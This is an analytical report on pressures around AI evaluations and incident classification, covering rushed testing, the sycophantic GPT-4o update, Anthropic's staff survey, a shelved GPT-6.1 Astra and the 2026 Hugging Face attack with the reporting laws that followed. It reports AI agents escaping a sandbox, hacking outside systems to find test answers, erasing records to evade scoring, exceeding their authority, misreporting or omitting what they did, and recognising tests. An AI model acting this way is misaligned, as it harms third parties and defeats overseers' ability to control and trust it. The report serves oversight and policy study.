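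Random assignment would do less inside an AI developer than it did in Gujarat. It stopped factories from choosing lenient auditors, and a developer could likewise stop product managers from choosing their evaluators. But the auditors also stopped depending on the factory for their fee, whereas the developer would still pay its evaluators. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence from a credit rating agency that position matters even within a single firm. An internal surveillance team there judged complex debt securities more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business. The agency didn't assign staff to those teams at random, so the surveillance team may simply have been more skilled.

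Back-checks and accuracy pay apply to AI evaluation where a second team can repeat the measurement. Repeating it is in one respect easier with AI than with factories, because a developer can store a model and test the same version again, while emissions change from day to day. But the auditors and the colleges in Gujarat used the same technology and standard procedures. Two honest teams of AI evaluators with different scoring rules could disagree widely, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show. A developer would have to fix the rules before testing, or evaluators would lose pay for reasonable choices.

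Other safety judgments cannot be checked by measuring again, as a pollution reading can. A second grader may disagree with the first about how severe an incident was, but no measurement will settle which of them is right. Waiting for the outcome does not help much either. Over 90% of defaults on the loans in the Indian experiment came within five months, but an estimate of a rare disaster could go untested for decades. If a three-month delay was enough to remove the extra effort that the penalty scheme produced, a reward that depends on events years away may do little to make an evaluator more careful now.

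Outsiders could check whether a developer's scores cluster just under its capability thresholds, as dust readings in Gujarat clustered just under the legal limit. Such a cluster would be a reason to look closer. But it would be harder to detect, because a developer launches only a few major models a year, while the Gujarat researchers had more than 1,000 pairs of readings.

More accurate measurement changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to punish them. Evaluators at a developer could become much more accurate without making its models safer if a bad result neither delays a launch nor hurts the company in any other way.

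## AI evaluations under a launch date

AI developers often choose a release date before their staff have finished testing the model, and staff who have to hurry may miss something. Haste is a different failure from biased measurement and from overruling, where evaluators raise a concern and whoever decides on the launch goes ahead anyway. More time for testing would help with haste but not with overruling.

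Most of what the public knows about such cases comes from the companies or from unnamed employees who spoke to journalists. Companies choose what to disclose, and readers cannot judge how much an unnamed employee saw or whether they had a grievance. The facts that both kinds of source agree on are the most reliable.

### GPT-4o in May 2024

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the first major model to go through the company's new procedure for measuring catastrophic risks. In July, The Washington Post reported that testers had completed the evaluations in one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Three unnamed people said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush. One said, "We basically failed at the process," and complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

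Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", although the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said it had also held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. Speaking anonymously, a representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that the evaluations took one week but said that was enough time to complete them. He admitted that the timing had been "squeezed".

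The representative had anticipated the problem, and in April he agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held practice runs, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

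Under the fallback plan, finding a danger would have changed which version OpenAI released without forcing anyone to cancel the event, so there was less reason to play the danger down. The plan is also some evidence that the leaders did not set the tight deadline to hide a bad result. But it could not protect anyone from a danger that a week of testing failed to reveal.

The article is good evidence of haste, but none of the people it quotes claims that anyone changed a score, and employees had expected the model to pass. It also quotes two former OpenAI employees. Jan Leike, who had led another safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of rushed safety work to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February and was describing earlier work.

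Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future. According to the representative, the team's own conclusion was "Let's not do it again."

### Shorter tests in 2025

Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testing times had fallen. Eight people familiar with the matter told the paper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate models and that the tests had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months testers had for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

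Elapsed time is only a rough measure of thoroughness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Software can run in hours tests that people once did by hand over weeks. It helps less with open-ended work, such as trying one more way to get a dangerous answer out of a model.

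Two more specific complaints are easier to assess than the number of days. The first concerns fine-tuning, or giving a model extra training on a dangerous task to see how well it could learn to do it. In its safety report on the o3-mini model, OpenAI said that the older GPT-4o could solve a certain biology task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, that it follows best practices, and that it documents them openly.

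The other complaint is that staff tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that the company then kept training. A former technical employee called this bad practice. The released model might have abilities that the tested version lacked. OpenAI maintained that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Anyone with both versions could check this by running the same tests on each.

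Either shortcut would tend to make a model look weaker than it is, but haste usually has that effect, so neither is evidence that the testers were biased. The pressure may not have come from anyone who cared about the results. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Frazier that developers look for safety measures that are effective enough, and cheap enough for the developers to keep their lead. If competitors set the pace, even an evaluator with a fixed salary and an independent manager would get only a few days for testing.

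### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April. Almost everything the public knows about the decision to launch comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published that week.

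OpenAI put such updates through several checks. Automated tests scored the model on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch but dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and patterns of use.

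The automated tests of OpenAI's update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some designers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the designers' subjective impressions. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and a week later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

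By this account, the failure was that the designers reported an impression that counted against the launch, and whoever made the decision gave it less weight than the numbers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reads the episode the same way, and says OpenAI's biggest miss was overruling the vibe checks on the basis of its automated tests and A/B tests.

The A/B test was also a poor check for this fault. For the update, OpenAI had trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes made the model more agreeable, and it then judged the update partly by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well on a test of approval, so the test was biased towards launch even if nobody at OpenAI intended that. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, later said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used this feedback, according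 to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

Hindsight makes the designers look more convincing than they may have seemed at the time. If they felt vaguely uneasy before many updates that turned out well, always deferring to them would have blocked a lot of good launches. OpenAI does not report how often the designers had such doubts, whom they reported to, how long they had with the model, or who made the decision. It also does not mention a deadline, so there is little reason to blame haste.

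OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. Keeping this promise would give evaluators more authority, which is the right kind of remedy when they are being overruled.

### Anthropic asks its own staff

Staff impressions carried much more weight at Anthropic when it released its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February 2026. Anthropic has a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, explains who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A team called Takeoff Intel tests the model's research abilities and writes a report, which a second team, Alignment Stress Testing,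 critiques. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decide.

Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to tell whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. In one test, it made a program run 427 times faster, well beyond the 300-fold speedup that represented 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who had to say whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement within three months, given better supporting software.

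Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of the models. This time Anthropic included people in general research and infrastructure jobs, because the heaviest users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. It set no pass mark in advance, but expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers.

Five of the 16 at first gave answers suggesting that the model was over the threshold or soon would be. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

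METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the same survey, which Anthropic had also used in a separate report on the risks of its models. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. The last column of the table uses METR's version of the result.

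| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answers | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic had a sensible reason to contact the employees whose answers implied more risk, because several had given other answers that seemed to conflict with their view of the threshold. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But METR objects that Anthropic followed up only with these employees. Someone who answered "unlikely" could also have misread the question, and a follow-up that leaves those people out can only lower the estimate of risk, even if everyone involved is sincere.

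METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It classed this as a minor issue. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, which did not suggest that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

METR considered the answer options a more serious problem. The lowest estimate staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. Even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. The wording may also have influenced the answers, because the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

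Sixteen people are also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and none had thought the model met the threshold, as many as one in six of its technical staff could plausibly have thought it did. METR also doubts that people can judge such things accurately, because of its experiments on how AI affects software developers' productivity.

Despite all this, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied heavily on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of such automation. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic seems to have reached the right conclusion from the survey, but the survey was too weak to support it. METR's review went through Anthropic, which could veto publication but made no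 redactions.

Anthropic also had less to gain from this ruling than it might seem. A model over the threshold needs stronger security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had decided to publish a report on that risk anyway, shortly after the launch. A different ruling might therefore have changed little about the release, so commercial interest is less likely to explain how the company ran the survey.

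Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected such assessments to become much more ambiguous. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi wrote "Yikes" about the use of a staff survey, but considered every other developer's system worse. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%. These changes would matter for more than one model, since Anthropic also included staff survey results in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

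### Time pressure in the same tests

Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively, under time pressure, to fix the software that was testing it. A model with hidden aims could have used this access to influence its own results. Anthropic found no sign of such aims and did not think the risk was significant in this case. But it warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

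Time limits also make the results of one of Anthropic's biology tests harder to interpret. Experts with PhDs tried to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus, with help from a Claude model. The group with Opus 4.6 had three days and made an average of 6.6 critical errors, while an earlier group with Opus 4.5 had four days and made 5.6. The newer model may have been less helpful, or its users may have needed the extra day. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the difference could come from the trial conditions.

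Anthropic had changed the warning threshold for the same test. It previously treated an average below 4.5 critical errors as an important signal of growing ability, and now required an average below 1.8. The company said the new figure better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. The change made warnings rarer, but it did not affect the outcome here, because the average of 6.6 critical errors was above both thresholds.

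### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in OpenAI's own tests. The company had planned to release it in October, and announced the decision on 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said on the record that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

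Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and misreported its own actions. It also did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not name the evaluations. OpenAI had just advertised GPT-6 Astra as a significant advance in alignment and as better than an earlier model at staying within its authorised scope, so the new model was falling short in an area the company had promoted.

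Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning it was less likely to ease off when a task became difficult. Jain said OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that the model would do things nobody had authorised.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is strong evidence that its evaluators could deliver bad news and that its leaders would sometimes act on it. The decision was an awkward admission just before a customer conference. The company was also expecting to sell shares to the public, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported in August.

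But releasing the model was also risky. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had since endorsed slower development. Another incident with a model that OpenAI knew overstepped its authority could have badly damaged the company. OpenAI also had other products to sell. GPT-6 Astra was already available, and a spokesperson said that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The leaders may therefore have been willing to hear what the evaluators told them.

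The press accounts do not report how long the tests took, who made the final decision, or whether anyone argued for a release. The findings come from OpenAI, and none of the accounts describes an outside check.

The decision also applied only to customers. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well, but had "an extremely high bar" for those it ships. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, had argued in July that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can already cause harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, an evaluation that stops a launch may come too late to prevent some of the harm.

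### The replacement released in November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

OpenAI's system card reports that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it also says they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 off the market, which was that it described its own work inaccurately. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause but released the models anyway.

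The new models may have had a milder form of the fault, or no comparable problem with staying in scope. Alternatively, OpenAI may have lowered its standards as commercial pressure grew. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores to tell which explanation is right, and the public accounts of the September decision do not include them. Pass marks are much harder to change unnoticed if a company publishes them before testing.

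Some test results changed the product before launch. Early tests showed that the new models were easier than GPT-6 Astra to trick into breaking their rules, so OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened restrictions on cybersecurity requests and admitted that this made the models less useful for permitted security work. OpenAI could have kept these unfavorable findings to itself.

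GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better during tests than in ordinary use will get scores that are too favourable, however independent its evaluators are. thezvi argues that evaluations become more misleading over time for such reasons, so a new model that matches the old one's score may be less safe.

### The missing evidence on pay and promotion

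No public record of these cases shows that an evaluator changed a result because of pay or the hope of promotion. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because developers do not usually publish their evaluators' performance reviews or bonus terms, and accounts of these launches seldom name the evaluators' managers.

The three people who spoke about GPT-4o in 2024 asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation if OpenAI learned that they had talked to a reporter. Their request does not show that anyone feared punishment for a bad test result. The resignations of Leike and Saunders fit the idea that stricter staff leave, but the Post's article does not report that the people who took over their work were more lenient.

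Outsiders know much more about pressure at Boeing than at AI companies because the FAA could fine Boeing for it, so investigators had a reason to work out who had texted whom about a delivery. Journalists who wrote about OpenAI's deadlines had to rely on what a few employees would tell them. The clearest bias in procedure among the AI cases was the one-sided follow-up to Anthropic's survey. It became public because Anthropic published the first answers and showed METR the questions.

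## Classifying AI incidents

Developers also measure safety by recording what goes wrong while their models run. For an event to become a recorded incident, a person or a monitoring program first has to detect it. Staff on duty then decide whether it needs attention (triage) and grade its severity. If the grade is high enough, they escalate the event to someone who can stop the work, and the company may then disclose it to regulators, victims or the public.

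An evaluation produces a score even if people dislike the result. But if the person on duty dismisses an event, the company may never grade or count it, and senior staff may never get the chance to disagree. High grades can also hurt the company by stopping some of its most valuable work, as OpenAI's pause in September 2026 did.

### What OpenAI staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that was not supposed to have internet access. The models worked as agents, using software tools and taking many steps without a person directing each one. They escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test's answers. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical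 Report* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents began leaving each other messages on an improvised message board, and some reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed examples of both |
| 27 June | Monitoring software flagged unusual activity in the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
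| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | Opened a security incident and took the service offline |
| 7 July | The repaired service was running again | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
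| 19–20 July | Monitoring software raised a new alert | Stopped the evaluation, found the link and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |

The monitoring software worked on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the people who reviewed its findings decided they weren't serious enough to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. One innocent explanation is that software that looks for intruders will raise alarms when models practise breaking into things, and responders who stopped every such run would soon have no results. But the test did not call for agents to exchange messages through a channel that nobody had meant them to have.

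Escalation also failed. By the end of June, an internal team and the responders had seen the message board, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board or its significance. When responders opened an incident on 5 July, they removed the agents' access, repaired the service and reported the flaw to the software's developer. These are sensible steps after a security breach, but they did not address the agents' tendency to look for a way out. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while the unintended channels were open, and its agents found a new one soon after the repair.

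OpenAI has since concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual safety and security categories. The category determines which specialists see the event, so a classifier can do harm by choosing the wrong one, even if the severity grade is reasonable.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI puts it more mildly, accepting that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The signals do look clearer in hindsight, since nobody in June knew which of many odd events would matter.

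### Slow detection and slow disclosure

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the attack* draws on a Wall Street Journal report. By OpenAI's account, it told Hugging Face on the day it found the evidence and told the public the next day. Almost all of the delay came before that, while OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved, though the headline could suggest that it kept the information to itself. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, which also fits ignorance better than concealment.

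No independent investigator has published a full check of this account. OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They studied how the agents reasoned and cooperated, not why staff let the evaluation continue.

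OpenAI also chose the period the investigators examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, and Greenblatt (2026) gives the same dates in his summary. The web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues lists 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out what an internal team saw in May, and the shorter one also leaves out the decisions of 27 June and 5 July. The investigators state that, apart from what they note in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

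METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would cover the conditions and safeguards at the time, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months but suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve internal records, so documents may also emerge that way.

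None of this shows that anyone played down the June alert to protect a bonus, a promotion or a launch. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the attack, so protecting that model's launch is an unlikely motive. Staff might still have hesitated to interrupt colleagues' work, but showing that would require separate evidence, such as messages about the drawbacks of stopping the run.

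OpenAI plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, what response each severity level requires, and who can pause the work. Such rules would give on-call staff less discretion and make a low severity level easier to challenge. The plan does not change who manages or pays the people who assign the levels.

### Other incidents in 2026

Other developers found similar problems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during evaluations, in incidents going back to April. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* mentions these alongside the OpenAI case, and Axios reports that Meta made a similar disclosure. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed an incident from May.

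Each date depends on how long the company took to notice the event and how long it then took to tell anyone. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Anthropic may have found the breaches only because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look, or it may have known about some of them for longer, and the two dates alone are not enough to tell which. Google's confirmation is a little more informative because a journalist had the story before the company made it public, but it does not show when Google's own staff knew.

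An Australian case makes it easier to separate the delay in discovering an incident from the delay in reporting it. AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. The access was discovered in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September. The reporting delay raises the harder questions about classification, since someone already had the information and had to decide what it was and whom to tell. They may have been checking the facts, waiting for legal advice or hoping to avoid embarrassment, and the dates don't show which.

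### Legal definitions and deadlines

In some places, a grade can also start a legal deadline. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, without authorisation and with death or injury as a result;
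- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

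The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four-part definition but a shorter deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, so it did not apply to the incidents of 2026.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, not this one. The deadlines for general-purpose models are in the European AI Office's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act.

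| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the clock starts | Developer discovers a critical safety incident | Developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
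| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets California's rule as covering only incidents that have definitely occurred. If so, a developer could argue that it has not discovered an incident while its staff are still debating the event, which gives it a reason not to settle the debate quickly. New York's rule removes much of this advantage because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the deadline. The EU code similarly covers cases where a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

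After the first report, the EU code also requires a company to send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must include an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. These are situations that could have become serious incidents but did not, and a company does not have to report them separately.

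The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. But both states exempt incident reports from public records laws, so a developer can file one without immediate embarrassment. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has also said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice.

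### Where two honest classifiers could differ

Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Yet the attack looks like the sort of event such laws were written for. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered California's law, New York's or a similar one in Illinois.

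Three of California's four categories are fairly easy to rule out. Nobody has reported a death or injury, which excludes the first and third. The second is a little harder, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was apparently far below $1 billion, so most classifiers would probably conclude that no catastrophic risk had materialised.

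Classifiers could disagree about whether the models' behavior was deception. OpenAI found that the models sometimes tried to erase or alter records so that the test's scoring software would not detect their cheating. One classifier could count this as deceiving the developer, since the developer relies on that software. Another could point out that OpenAI found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers, and that no attempt it observed changed the records its graders and monitors see.

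They would next have to decide whether the deception happened in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out how well the models could hack, so the episode began in a test of dangerous behaviour. But OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not to find out whether the models would attack other companies or hide their cheating.

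The last question is whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's report supports both answers. It describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents going on the offensive without authorisation, and as a critical shift in the security landscape. It also reports that the models were much less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions used in OpenAI's products. Someone who grades the incident mainly on what the models can do will give it a higher grade than someone who focuses on the products customers use.

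An honest classifier could therefore answer any one of these three questions in a way that excludes the event from this category. This makes the definition easy to exploit, since a biased classifier needs only one plausible doubt. Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so he may not have had the evidence about deception that is now public.

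Under New York's rule, the same disagreement could lead to a report. If one competent classifier concludes that the event qualifies, the developer may struggle to argue that nobody could reasonably believe it does. The attack fits the EU code much better, because the code lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches and requires no injury. A classifier could still ask whether the duty covers a research prototype that was never for sale, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives companies some leeway.

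The date of discovery is also debatable. The next table shows when a report would have been due if the event qualified and New York's law had been in force.

| Date of discovery | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

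If the earlier date were used, the New York and EU reports would have been due before the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. A regulator might not have acted in time, but OpenAI would have had to explain in writing what its agents had done before the agents did it to someone else. But the case for the earlier date is weaker, because on 5 July the known damage was still confined to OpenAI.

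*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget. That wording fits the attack on Hugging Face well, but it fits the events of 27 June and 5 July less well because the agents were still mostly attacking OpenAI's own systems. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, also thinks the law's failure to cover the attack was a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

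California will ask developers to explain on its reporting form why an incident qualifies, but SB 53 does not require them to record why other events did not qualify. If developers kept such records, a second grader could classify a random sample of the dismissed events without seeing the first decision, and the company could see whether its first graders consistently favoured the lower grade.

### Bonuses for low incident counts

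Many employers outside AI have tried to improve safety by rewarding staff when few accidents occur. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had "rate-based" programmes, which reward workers for low rates of reported injuries and illnesses. Experts and industry officials told the GAO that these programmes may discourage workers from reporting injuries.

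The research evidence was thinner than this advice suggests. The GAO found only six studies of the effects of safety incentives, and neither of the two that examined reporting found a link. Two studies are too few to show that the schemes are harmless, and underreporting is hard to study because researchers have to count injuries that nobody reported. The GAO's review is therefore better support for a plausible warning than for any estimate of how many injuries go unreported.

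An incident count falls when fewer incidents happen, but also when staff report fewer of them. Suppose a company has 40 incidents a year and staff report three-quarters of them, so the official count is 30. The company then introduces a bonus for low counts. Incidents fall to 36, but staff now report only half of them, so the count drops to 18. The company would announce a 40% improvement when incidents had fallen by only 10%. The number of unreported incidents, which the company could have learned from, would also have risen from 10 to 18.

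Serious AI incidents are rare, so a single grade could decide a bonus. For example, a team might average two serious incidents a year, occurring independently, and earn a bonus if it records no more than one. With honest grading, it would earn the bonus in about 41% of years. If it downgraded one debatable incident whenever that would help, it would earn the bonus in about 68% of years, without anyone having to hide an incident. If the whole team shared the bonus, anyone who insisted on the higher grade would cost their colleagues money.

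Managers can also lower a count by changing what qualifies as an incident, much as Wells Fargo's detection thresholds limited how many employees it caught. A fall in the count is more convincing if the definition, the monitoring and the number of people looking for incidents have stayed the same.

The public accounts of the 2026 incidents do not describe any bonus for low counts. But informal incentives could have the same effect, for example if managers mention a clean record in performance reviews or investors start to compare companies' totals. The GAO also described "behaviour-based" programmes, which reward actions such as suggesting safety improvements. An AI developer could reward staff for reporting near misses promptly and explaining their grades well. Staff might then file trivial reports to earn the reward, but too many trivial reports are easier to correct than too few serious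 ones, because a reviewer can see the trivial reports.

### Protection for staff who dispute a classification

An employee who thinks a colleague or manager has graded an incident too low may need legal protection to say so. California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it should apply to most people who classify serious incidents. Other employees keep their rights under the state's general whistleblower law.

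A developer may not punish covered employees, or use a contract to silence them, for revealing what they have reasonable cause to believe is either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's rules for developers. Those rules include reporting critical safety incidents and, for large developers, following their own published safety frameworks. The employee's belief does not have to be correct, so someone who reasonably believed that the Hugging Face attack was a critical safety incident could have told the attorney general that OpenAI had failed to report it, even if a court later agreed with Snow.

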